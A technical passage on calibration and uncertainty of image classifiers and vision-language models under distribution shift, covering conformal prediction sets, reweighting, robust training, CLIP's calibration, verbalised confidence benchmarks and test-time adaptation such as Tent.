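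Even a detector with a low miss rate would still raise false alarms, because at this threshold it rejects 5% of familiar images. If one image in 1,000 shows an unknown class and the detector misses 17% of those, 100,000 images produce 83 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match pictures to written class names. For SigLIP 2, the best score based only on the 1,000 known names missed 72% of the new images. Adding about 20 names per class, written by a language model for similar but unlisted things, reduced this to 51%. Adding the true names of the unknown classes reduced it to 6%. The model's features could thus distinguish most of these images when the unknown classes were named, but nobody has a complete list of what a deployed system might encounter.

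## Conformal prediction sets when the data have shifted

A classifier that is uncertain whether an image shows a dog or a wolf can return both labels. Conformal prediction determines how many labels to return and guarantees that the share of sets containing the true class, called the coverage, meets a rate chosen in advance, such as 90%. The guarantee holds for any network, however badly calibrated, but it can fail under distribution shift.

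### Building the sets

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained network and some labelled images held out from training. With 99 of these calibration images and a 90% target, it works as follows:

1. Score how poorly each calibration image's true class fits the network's output. The simplest score is 1 minus the probability of the true class.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. For n images and an allowed miss rate α, the general rule takes the k-th smallest, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.
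3. For a new image, score every class and return all those at or below the threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the system returns every class with a probability of at least 15%. A photograph with 84% dog, 11% wolf and 4% fox gets the set {dog}, and one with 55% dog, 35% wolf and 10% fox gets {dog, wolf}. Writing C(X) for the set, the guarantee is

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

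The coverage guarantee rests on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 calibration images and the new one is equally probable. Images drawn independently from one distribution satisfy this. The score of the new image's true class is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 (lowest) to 100 among the 100 scores. If its rank is 90 or lower, which happens 90 times in 100, the score is within the threshold and the set contains the true class. This holds whatever the network's accuracy, but accuracy affects the size of the sets, because they stay small only if the score ranks true classes ahead of wrong ones (Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026, *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*).

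The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn. With a single set of 99 images, the actual coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. With 9,999 images, the difference is about 0.3 points. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a stricter guarantee, in which coverage reaches the target for all but a small fraction of calibration sets. This requires a somewhat higher threshold.

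### Three ways to score a class

The score in step 1 is known as LAC, for least ambiguous classifier. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) instead add up the probabilities of the class and of every class ranked above it. Regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a penalty λ for each rank beyond a chosen rank r:

$$s_{\text{LAC}} = 1 - p_y, \qquad s_{\text{APS}} = \sum_{j:\,p_j \ge p_y} p_j, \qquad s_{\text{RAPS}} = s_{\text{APS}} + \lambda \max(0, \text{rank}(y) - r)$$

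For the first photograph above, with λ = 0.1 and r = 1, the scores are:

| Class | Probability | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.844 | 0.156 | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| Wolf | 0.114 | 0.886 | 0.958 | 1.058 |
| Fox | 0.042 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 1.200 |

All three scores give 90% coverage on familiar data but distribute it differently across classes. Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues applied them to 17 large pretrained models in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024). For one CLIP model on ImageNet, the average set held 3.0 classes with LAC, 3.7 with RAPS and 9.5 with APS. With its larger sets, APS covered the worst-served class 56% of the time, compared with 43% for LAC and 42% for RAPS.

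### How a shift breaks the guarantee

The threshold is set on the calibration images and doesn't change after a shift, but the probability the model gives the true class usually falls. Suppose the true class gets less than 15% on one in ten clear photographs, so the threshold is 0.85. If the true class gets less than 15% on three in ten foggy photographs, coverage in fog is 70%. For an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, coverage is zero, because the true class isn't one the model can predict.

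LAC and APS scores respond to a shift in opposite ways. Suppose noise makes a network spread its probability almost evenly over ten classes. LAC with a threshold of 0.85 returns an empty set, because no class reaches a probability of 15%, while APS with a threshold of 0.95 returns nine classes.

Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, tested conformal prediction sets on shifted ImageNet photographs. They set the thresholds on half of the ordinary test photographs and used the same thresholds for the shifted ones. The table gives results for a Vision Transformer, whose accuracy fell from 85% to an average of 65% over five severities when software reduced the contrast.

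| Score | Coverage, ordinary | Classes per set | Coverage, low contrast | Classes per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 0.900 | 1.2 | 0.682 | 1.0 |
| APS | 0.900 | 4.6 | 0.913 | 82.5 |
| RAPS | 0.899 | 1.5 | 0.794 | 3.2 |

The LAC sets became smaller as the network became less accurate, so a user who took a small set as a sign of certainty would have been misled. APS kept its coverage by returning 18 times as many classes. Even on ImageNet-V2, whose makers tried to copy ImageNet's original collection procedure, LAC's coverage dropped to about 81% for all six networks in the study.

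### Reweighting the calibration images

If some kinds of image become more common in use, engineers can make the matching calibration images count for more. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced this method in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Each calibration image gets a weight w(x), the number of times as common such an image is in use as in the calibration data. The threshold for a new image x becomes

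$$\hat{q}(x) = \min\left\{ q : \frac{\sum_{i:\, s_i \le q} w(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i) + w(x)} \ge 1 - \alpha \right\}$$

With equal weights and 99 images, this is again the 90th smallest score.

Suppose the calibration data consist of 80 day images and 20 night images, and a threshold covers 95% of the day images and 70% of the night images, for an average of 90%. In winter, with half the driving at night, coverage would fall to 82.5%. Reweighting gives each day image a weight of 0.625 and each night image a weight of 2.5, which raises the threshold. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that the threshold instead falls when easy images become more common, so the sets get smaller.

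Weighting makes the threshold less stable because a few images carry much of the weight. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of calibration images is (Σw)²/Σw², which gives 64 instead of 100 in the driving example. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes coverage as more variable than it would be with the same number of images and no shift.

The engineer must also know the weights or estimate them from unlabelled images of the new setting, for example by training a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. If the weights are estimated, the guarantee depends on how good those estimates are. As with multicalibration, every kind of image met in use must also occur in the calibration data, a condition that *KMM-CP* (2026) states formally. The condition fails if the second classifier can always tell an old scanner's images from a new one's.

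These weights assume covariate shift. For label shift, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same construction with the ratio of new to old class frequencies. Neither version restores the guarantee if a new scanner changes which label a given pattern of pixels indicates.

### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

Some systems learn the true answer after each prediction and can use it to correct the threshold. Gibbs and Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference for this purpose in 2021. The system keeps a working miss rate α_t, which starts at the target α, and updates it after each label:

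$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the true class and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when one set in ten misses.

Whatever the shift, the miss rate over the first T images is within 91/T of the target, which is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 images and 0.9 after 10,000. The bound holds because the working rate stays between about 0 and 1. Once the rate reaches zero, the system returns every class and can't miss, so the next update raises the rate. Once it reaches 1, the system returns no classes and must miss, so the next update lowers it. Adding up the updates then gives the bound.

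Updating prediction sets online requires a steady supply of labels. A biopsy result can take weeks, and a car's vision system may never receive labels for the images it records. If labels arrive 500 images late, the system makes 500 predictions before its first correction, and later corrections may reflect conditions that have already passed. If a clinic takes biopsies only from patients it recalls, the labels also provide little information about the patients it doesn't recall. The coverage guarantee applies only to the average over time, so sets that are larger than necessary by day can offset misses at night.

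### Preparing for the worst case

Engineers with no data from the new setting can choose a limit on the size of the shift and protect against every shift within it. Long and colleagues compare two corrections. The first raises the quantile level. If a shift can change the scores of at most 5% of images, in any way, aiming for 95% coverage on familiar data guarantees at least 90% after the shift. With 99 calibration images, the threshold moves from the 90th smallest score to the 95th. The second adds a fixed amount to the threshold. If a shift can raise any true class's score by at most 0.1, a threshold of 0.85 becomes 0.95, and the set then includes every class with a probability of at least 5%.

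Both corrections enlarge the sets for all images, including familiar ones. If the shift could change 10% of images arbitrarily, the first correction would require 100% coverage, so every set would include every class. The guarantee also fails if the real shift exceeds the limit, and checking this requires data from the new setting.

### Unknown mixtures of known groups

A less cautious assumption is that new images come from the same groups as the calibration images, in unknown proportions. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a second network to estimate the probability λ_k that an image comes from group k. Where group k has n_k calibration images and m_k(q) of them score q or less, the threshold is the smallest q for which

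$$\sum_k \lambda_k \, \frac{m_k(q)}{n_k + 1} \ge 1 - \alpha$$

An image that probably belongs to a hard group gets a higher threshold. The guarantee holds if the group probabilities are calibrated on every mixture of groups the system might encounter. A second version averages the probabilities over a batch of new images and requires only that average to be correct. A third version uses no group labels. It keeps the 10% of calibration images whose features are most similar to the new image's and gives the closest ones the most weight.

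Wang and colleagues sorted ImageNet classes into 26 groups of three and tested a Vision Transformer on 100 random mixtures, with a target coverage of 95%. Ordinary split conformal prediction missed the target on some mixtures. Both versions with known groups reached it on all of them, and the version without group labels reached it on most. A worst-case method that used the threshold of the hardest group also reached the target on every mixture, but its coverage was far above 95%. Because the groups were sets of classes, the experiment changed how often each class appeared. It did not test images from a new camera or hospital, which may belong to none of the known groups.

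### Classes hidden by the average

All these repairs aim at average coverage, which can look acceptable even when some classes get almost none. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, three families of models that match images to written class names. They set an APS threshold for a 90% coverage target on 25,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, then applied it to ImageNet-Sketch.

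Average coverage was about 86% for all three families, but 10% to 12% of the classes had coverage below 70%, and in the worst class no set contained the true label. Chance can't explain this, because almost no class fell below 70% when Sharma and Dutta simulated a predictor with exactly 90% coverage in every class, tested on about 50 images per class. They also report that 41% to 44% of classes fell below the 90% target, but that figure means much less, since about 38% would do so by chance with 50 images each.

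Average coverage stays high because the easy images raise it. When a model's top answer was right, its set contained the true class 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 65% to 75% when the top answer was wrong. Classes the model often got wrong therefore had the lowest coverage. Across classes, the correlation between coverage and accuracy on sketches was about 0.7. For CLIP, the correlation between coverage on sketches and accuracy on photographs was only 0.14, and no other measure from the photographs correlated much more strongly. An engineer with only the original test data would not have known which classes were at risk.

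Coverage can be much lower for some classes than on average, even without a shift. On photographs of 196 car models, with calibration and test images from the same source, CLIP's prediction sets had 90% coverage on average but 18% for the worst class. Coverage can also vary between groups of images that aren't defined by class. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), the test images were 90% clean CIFAR-10 photographs and 10% corrupted ones. Ordinary conformal sets reached 90% coverage on average but fell short on images whose nearest neighbours the network often misclassified.

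### Repairs that left the worst class uncovered

Sharma and Dutta then tried several repairs. The table gives the results for CLIP on sketches.

| Method | Data from sketches | Average coverage | Worst class | Classes per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | None | 0.862 | 0.00 | 26.7 |
| A threshold per class, from photographs | None | 0.873 | 0.00 | 45.3 |
| Shared thresholds for similar classes | None | 0.830 | 0.00 | 29.6 |
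| Conf-OT | Unlabelled images | 0.898 | 0.00 | 27.9 |
| A threshold per class, from sketches | Labelled images | 0.911 | 0.75 | 39.2 |

Setting a separate threshold for each class raised the worst class's coverage on photographs from about 20% to over 50%. These thresholds didn't carry over to sketches, because the classes that needed a high threshold there were mostly different. Conf-OT, which uses unlabelled sketches to align the two sets of scores, restored average coverage but not the worst class's. Setting class thresholds from the model's own labels for the sketches reduced average coverage to between 61% and 71% across the three families, probably because those labels were wrong for exactly the classes with low coverage.

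Raising the coverage target didn't solve the problem either. With a 99.9% target, coverage for the worst class reached 31%, and the average set contained 453 of the 1,000 classes.

Only labelled sketches helped much. The worst class's 75% coverage is below the target, but chance alone could produce a figure as low as 70%, so it may not indicate a real shortfall. This approach needed many labels. With five per class, the rule for a 90% target requires the sixth smallest score when there are only five, so the system has to return all 1,000 classes. With ten per class, coverage for the worst class reached only 41% to 46%. With 15 per class, or 15,000 in total, it reached 50% to 55%.

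### Studies that found coverage stable

Fillioux and colleagues reported more reassuring results for large pretrained models. They set thresholds on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. With APS, average coverage met or nearly met the 90% target on all four, while coverage with LAC and RAPS often fell below it.

This is compatible with Sharma and Dutta's result, because average coverage can stay stable while coverage varies widely between classes. If nine tenths of the classes had 90% coverage and the rest had 50%, the average would still be 86%. Fillioux and colleagues also found classes with zero coverage under shift for both APS and RAPS, though fewer classes were far below the target with APS.

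Average coverage is less stable across a wider range of models. On ImageNet-A, Sharma and Dutta measured APS coverage of 82% for CLIP, 74% for SigLIP and 65% for OpenCLIP. Coverage was lower for models whose true-class scores had risen more since calibration. On ImageNet-R, coverage stayed between 87% and 91%. A buyer can't assume that a result for one pretrained model applies to another, even with the same conformal score and the same shift.

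### Sets too large to use

Prediction sets can meet their coverage target and still be too large to be useful. When Kasa and Taylor tested another transformer on low-contrast photographs, APS sets had 98% coverage but contained 216 classes on average. When they set a separate APS threshold for each species in a collection of plant photographs, the sets contained the right species more than 99% of the time, but for one network they listed 644 species on average. The same problem can occur when there are few possible answers. In *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (Azad, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), the average set for a hard test with up to ten answer options per question contained seven to nine options, depending on the model.

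Large sets can result from the shape of the probability distribution rather than real uncertainty. APS adds up small probabilities, so a long tail of unlikely classes can fill a set. Fillioux and colleagues compared CLIP with a transformer trained only on labelled ImageNet photographs. The ImageNet model was slightly more accurate, but its APS sets averaged 39 classes, compared with 9.5 for CLIP. Better calibration can also enlarge the sets. For one DINOv2 model, temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.029 to 0.018 but raised the average APS set size from 7.5 to 10.5 classes, while the average LAC set size stayed at 1.4.

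SigLIP is a more extreme case. It scores each class separately, so its raw outputs don't add up to one, and APS sets built from them contained 940 of the 1,000 classes on sketches. Applying a softmax to the outputs reduced this to about nine. Coverage reports should therefore always include the average set size.

Large sets were also less likely to contain the right answer. On sketches, sets of more than 100 classes contained it 59% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, while sets of one class did so about 90% of the time or slightly more. A system could defer images with large sets to a person, but Sharma and Dutta found that choosing which images to defer by ordinary softmax confidence worked about equally well.

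## Robust training, large-scale pretraining and adaptation at test time

Prediction sets and confidence corrections mostly do not correct a network's mistakes. Engineers can also try to make the network more accurate on shifted images by changing how they train it, starting from a model pretrained on a huge collection of images, or letting it adjust to new images after deployment. Each method can change the network's confidence as well as its accuracy. If accuracy on foggy photographs rises from 60% to 70% while average confidence rises from 75% to 95%, the network makes fewer errors, but its overconfidence grows from 15 points to 25.

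### Training on altered images

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the training images, so that the network learns to ignore the alterations. The difficulty is that a network trained on one kind of noise or blur often copes with that kind alone. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, dealt with this by mixing many random alterations:

1. Make three copies of a photograph and put each through a random chain of one to three simple operations, such as rotating it or reducing its number of shades.
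2. Blend the three copies using random weights that add up to one.
3. Blend the result with the original photograph, again in a random proportion.
4. Repeat the process to get a second altered version.

The blending keeps the picture recognisable, which a long chain of operations would not. The network then learns to classify the original correctly and to give all three versions similar probabilities. With p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the three predictions and M for their average, the loss is

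$$-\log p_{1,y} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} \text{KL}(p_i \,\|\, M)$$

Suppose the network predicts 90% dog and 10% wolf for both the original and one altered version, but 30% dog and 70% wolf for the other altered version. The average is 70% dog, and the second term is 0.19λ. It would be zero if all three predictions agreed.

The team left out every operation that resembled the benchmark's corruptions, including noise, blur, contrast and brightness. The error rate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, averaged over four networks, still fell from 29.0% with standard training to 12.5%. Mixup reached 23.5%, and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, did slightly worse than standard training. Calibration error also fell on both clean and corrupted images, probably because the second term pulls the prediction on the original towards the average of the three. If the network's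 prediction on an altered version has low confidence, training lowers its confidence on the original too.

The benefit of augmentation depends on the type of shift. Augmentation helps little when the contents of the pictures change instead of their texture, as the earlier test on shop fronts showed.

### Training on several hospitals or cameras

Domain-generalisation methods train on images from several sources, such as hospitals, with each image labelled by source. Some penalise features that differ between hospitals, in the hope that the remaining features will also work at a new hospital. Others give more weight to images from the hospital where the network currently performs worst.

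The natural baseline is ordinary training on the same pooled images. DomainBed, a 2020 test bed that tuned all methods with equal care, found none that clearly beat this baseline across its datasets. Matching features between hospitals can also remove useful information. For example, if one hospital sees more advanced cancers, its features should differ from those of other hospitals.

When images come from several hospitals, engineers can train a model on all the hospitals but one, measure how far its confidence exceeds its accuracy on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. The results give a range of plausible values for the model's overconfidence at a new hospital, which a test set drawn from the training hospitals can't provide.

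### When shifted accuracy follows familiar accuracy

Many apparent gains in robustness come from models simply being better overall. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted images against its accuracy on familiar ones. For many shifts, the points fell close to a line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}) + b$$

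Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and a and b are fitted separately for each pair of datasets. If a is 0.9 and b is −0.4, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar images should get 77.4% on shifted ones, and a model with 95% should get 86.0%. If the first model instead gets 80% on shifted images, its effective robustness is 2.6 percentage points, its height above the line.

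The line fit closely, accounting for 99.6% of the variation between 219 ImageNet models on ImageNet-V2 and 98.4% between 162 models on satellite images from later years. Changing the network's size, training time or amount of training data moved a model along the line but not off it. Even old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern networks. AugMix is an exception by this standard, because it more than halved the error on corrupted photographs while keeping accuracy on clean ones.

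Larger networks often look more robust for the same reason. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on gradually stronger changes, found smaller drops in accuracy for larger versions of one transformer. With accuracy on familiar data controlled for, the correlation between size and accuracy on shifted data was −0.36, so size itself brought no benefit.

The linear trend does not hold for some shifts, including one of the most practical. On Camelyon17, where the test tissue comes from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on tissue from the training hospitals scored between about 50%, which is chance, and 95% on tissue from the new one. Strong augmentation reduced this spread but did not remove it. The trend also failed on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise.

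Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong training labels combined with irrelevant features are enough to make the correlation even turn negative. A network can fit a mislabelled image only by relying on an irrelevant detail. This may reduce accuracy only slightly on familiar images, but it can cause many errors once those details change.

None of this predicts a model's confidence, since two models at the same point on the line can be overconfident by different amounts. In the satellite tests of Lehmann and colleagues, cloud disrupted the ranking of models by calibration much more than the ranking by accuracy.

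### How CLIP classifies

Pretraining on other images sometimes lifts models off the line. Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining put models on a different line for wildlife cameras, but left them on the ordinary one for CIFAR-10 and satellite images. The best-known departures came from CLIP, which needs no labelled training images for the task at hand. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, set out how it classifies a picture:

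1. Write a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog".
2. Run each prompt through a text encoder, which turns it into a vector e_k.
3. Run the picture through an image encoder, which turns it into a vector v of the same length.
4. Compute the cosine similarity s_k between v and each e_k, and apply a softmax with temperature τ:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

If the similarities are 0.28 for dog, 0.25 for wolf and 0.20 for fox, the confidence in dog is 95% with τ at CLIP's usual value of 0.01, and 81% with τ at 0.02. Confidence therefore depends on small differences in similarity, and its overall level depends on τ.

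CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in its training images, its use of captions, its loss and its prompts, any of which could have explained its robustness. The images are probably the main cause, since Mayilvahanan and colleagues traced most of CLIP's advantage on drawings and paintings to similar pictures in its training set.

CLIP's confidence also holds up surprisingly well. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, measured the following for a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder:

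| Test set | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 58.2% | 0.020 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 51.5% | 0.030 |
| ImageNet-R | 56.1% | 0.010 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 33.3% | 0.031 |
| ImageNet-A | 21.8% | 0.213 |

Accuracy was 25 points lower on sketches than on ordinary photographs, but average confidence on sketches stayed within about 3 points of accuracy. The large error on ImageNet-A is harder to interpret because of how that set was filtered. The conformal audits of CLIP also showed that good average calibration can hide poor results on individual classes. Pretraining also improved calibration in tests by Roschewitz and colleagues, but Lehmann and colleagues' satellite encoders were badly overconfident under cloud cover.

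### What fine-tuning takes away

Engineers usually fine-tune CLIP on their own labelled images, which raises accuracy on similar images but can lower it on different ones. If the training set contains only photographs, fine-tuning can overwrite the features CLIP uses to recognise drawings, because the loss does not penalise changes to them.

TeCoA is an extreme case in Sheng and colleagues' results. It retrains CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet photographs that an attacker has subtly altered, so that the encoder learns to resist such attacks. Average accuracy on ten other datasets was 36.2%, against 55.8% for the original CLIP, and accuracy on food photographs fell from 74% to 28%. Training against attacks usually lowers accuracy in itself, so ordinary fine-tuning should do less harm. CoOp, which leaves both encoders unchanged and learns only the words of the prompt from 16 ImageNet pictures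 per class, averaged 56.2%.

There is less evidence on calibration. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, cites a 2024 study by Oh and colleagues in which standard fine-tuning worsened the calibration of vision-language models on shifted data. One would expect this, because fine-tuning brings back the usual training loss, which encourages overconfidence.

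A cheap way to keep some of the original model is to average its weights with the fine-tuned ones:

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

For a single linear layer, averaging the weights gives exactly the average of the two outputs. In a deep network this is only approximately true, and it holds because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and usually doesn't move them far. Averaging two networks trained from different random starts would normally produce a network much less accurate than either. An intermediate λ can keep most of the accuracy gained on the new photographs and recover much of the accuracy lost on sketches and renditions. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than CLIP itself. Like other kinds of averaging, weight averaging may lower confidence relative to accuracy, so engineers should refit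 the temperature after choosing λ.

### Uncertainty from how common an image is

CLIP places each picture at a single point and gives no sign of how well it knows that part of the space. Most methods for adding uncertainty to such models address only ambiguity in the data. Of the nine earlier methods that Ju, Nautiyal and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching*, list, six cover aleatoric uncertainty alone. Their own method, REPVLM, estimates epistemic uncertainty from how densely other pictures fill the region around a new one:

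1. Scale every picture's vector to length one, so that all the vectors lie on a sphere.
2. Train a small network to move points spread evenly over the sphere along its surface until they are distributed like the vectors of a large set of captioned pictures.
3. For a new picture, run this movement backwards and record how much it squeezes or stretches the space around the point, which gives the density p(v).
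4. Use −log p(v) as the uncertainty.

The argument for this score has three steps. First, where training images are common, training should make the output insensitive to small changes in the weights. Second, low sensitivity means that all plausible settings of the weights agree, which is what low epistemic uncertainty means. Third, images that are common in training should lie in dense parts of the sphere. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics supports the first step only on average over the training images, and that the third is an assumption nobody has proved for models like CLIP.

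They report a near-perfect correlation between the score and prediction error, and better selective prediction than earlier methods. The score is limited because it depends only on the image, so it is the same whether the model must distinguish a dog from a tractor or one breed of terrier from another. Softmax confidence does reflect the list of classes, which is a reason to keep both.

### Confidence put into words

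Newer vision-language models answer questions about images in sentences, and users can ask them for a numerical confidence score. The number a model writes need not match the probabilities it used to choose the words of its answer.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) describes an early test, from 2025, of GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on pictures with noise, blur and heavy compression. All three were overconfident, and their expected calibration error (ECE) rose as the damage got worse.

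Ortiz tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, removing frames rather than damaging them. The model answered first from up to 18 frames per video and then from six. With the full set of frames, its stated confidence was well calibrated (ECE 0.018). Raising the confidence threshold for answering cut the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, but also reduced the answer rate from 98.7% to 63.7%. With six frames, the median confidence was still 0.9, and Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not reflect a lack of evidence.

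The same data support a milder reading. With six frames, the error rate at the same threshold was still about 9%, because the answer rate dropped to 53.7%. The median confidence had not changed, but enough other confidences had fallen below the threshold to keep it useful. Only about 160 answers remained, though, so that error rate is uncertain by several percentage points.

A model's stated confidence may not be based on the description it wrote beforehand, even if that description is careful. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), a model first wrote out what it saw in the picture, then its reasoning, and finally a confidence for each. Varying what the model had written often made little difference to its confidence. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the distribution of its confidence in what it saw barely changed in 64% to 73% of cases. After training meant to improve calibration,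 this rose to between 70% and 79%. These results do not prove that the confidence values are wrong, because a model could in principle judge its confidence directly from the picture.

The calibration training in that test came from *VL-Calibration* (2026), which separates confidence in visual perception from confidence in reasoning. In a manual review of 1,000 answers, the main source of confident errors was the model describing things that were not in the picture or misreading things that were.

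More capable models are not reliably better at stating confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 leading models, and the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better than older ones. The benchmark included no questions about images, and *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) describes the effect of scale on confidence when images are degraded as untested.

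### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) provide data on how well this could work with the newest models. They wrote 136 families of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, and asked 18 models each question six times. Their strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each. A model that was right 99% of the time, independently on each try, would get all 16 answers right only 85% of the time.

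GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and had a strict score of 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0% on the same measures, with refusals accounting for 4.4 points of the shortfall. These numbers don't estimate how often the models fail on ordinary pictures, because the team kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, a filter much like the one used for ImageNet-A.

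On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model answered correctly on some tries and wrongly on others. Repeating the question would expose many of these errors. The other half came from questions that the model got wrong all six times, and repeating those may only produce the same wrong answer. A second model is not a dependable check either. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version and rarely failed the other three.

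Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of cases and miscounted objects in 23%. Another AI model classified the errors, and a second one agreed with it in 84% of cases. Because 58% of the questions included pictures, visual errors were over-represented, but by less than the 73% alone suggests.

Longer reasoning helped little on visual tasks. When the team cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual tasks, compared with a fall from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following ones. Once a model has misread an image, further reasoning seems mostly to build on the mistake.

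Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the wrong answers examined, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not count hedging in correct answers, so these figures do not show whether hedged answers are more likely to be wrong.

Perception was also a weak point in two other benchmarks from autumn 2026. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), perception errors accounted for 53% of 8,573 failed first attempts at intuitive visual questions, and abstract reasoning errors for 5%. When five or more models failed the same task, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason. Agreement between leading models is therefore weaker evidence on visual questions than it looks. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found difficulties across many visual abilities. GPT-6 Astra was the sole leader in 11 of the 21 abilities but trailed another model in judging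 colour.

### Updating normalisation statistics

The simplest kind of test-time adaptation uses the incoming images to update a few averages stored in the network. Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which bring each feature f to a standard range and then apply a learned scale γ and shift β:

$$f' = \gamma\,\frac{f-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

During training, the mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the current batch of images, and the network stores running averages of them for later use. These averages can be wrong for images taken with a new camera or in fog. Suppose a feature had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, but has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 in fog. A value of 7 is then above average for a foggy image. Normalizing it with the stored averages gives (7 − 10)/2 = −1.5, as if the feature were unusually weak, while normalizing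 it with the mean and standard deviation of the foggy images gives (7 − 6)/1 = +1.

This update needs no labels and doesn't push the model towards confident predictions. It assumes that the new images differ from the training images in appearance but contain a similar mix of classes. If a wildlife camera sends a batch containing only wolves, normalising by that batch removes part of what the wolves have in common. Small batches also give noisy averages. Most Vision Transformers have no batch normalisation layers, so they have no stored averages to update.

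### Why Tent makes networks overconfident

Tent, introduced in 2020, goes a step further and trains the network on its own predictions:

1. Take a batch of new images and normalise it by its own mean and standard deviation.
2. Compute the class probabilities for each image.
3. Average the entropy of these predictions over the batch.
4. Adjust only the scales γ and shifts β, in the direction that lowers the average entropy.
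5. Keep the adjusted values and move on to the next batch.

Entropy minimization is based on the idea that confident predictions are usually right, so changes that make the network more confident may also bring the features of new images back to where the classifier can use them. But entropy is lowest when the network assigns 100% probability to one class, whether or not that class is correct.

With two classes, one can see exactly what goes wrong. Let z be the gap between the two logits, p the resulting probability of the first class and q the true probability. The slopes of the usual expected loss L and of the entropy H are

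$$\frac{dL}{dz} = p - q, \qquad \frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p\,(1-p)$$

The usual loss stops pushing z when p equals q. Minimising entropy pushes z away from zero whatever q is, as long as p is below 100%, and the push is strongest at a confidence of about 82%. Suppose a network classifies 100 similar foggy images with 60% confidence and is right on 60 of them. Enough steps of entropy minimisation would raise its confidence towards 100%. If the predicted classes stayed the same, accuracy would stay at 60% and ECE would rise from 0 towards 0.4. In the worst case, the network collapses and gives every image the same class, which also has zero entropy.

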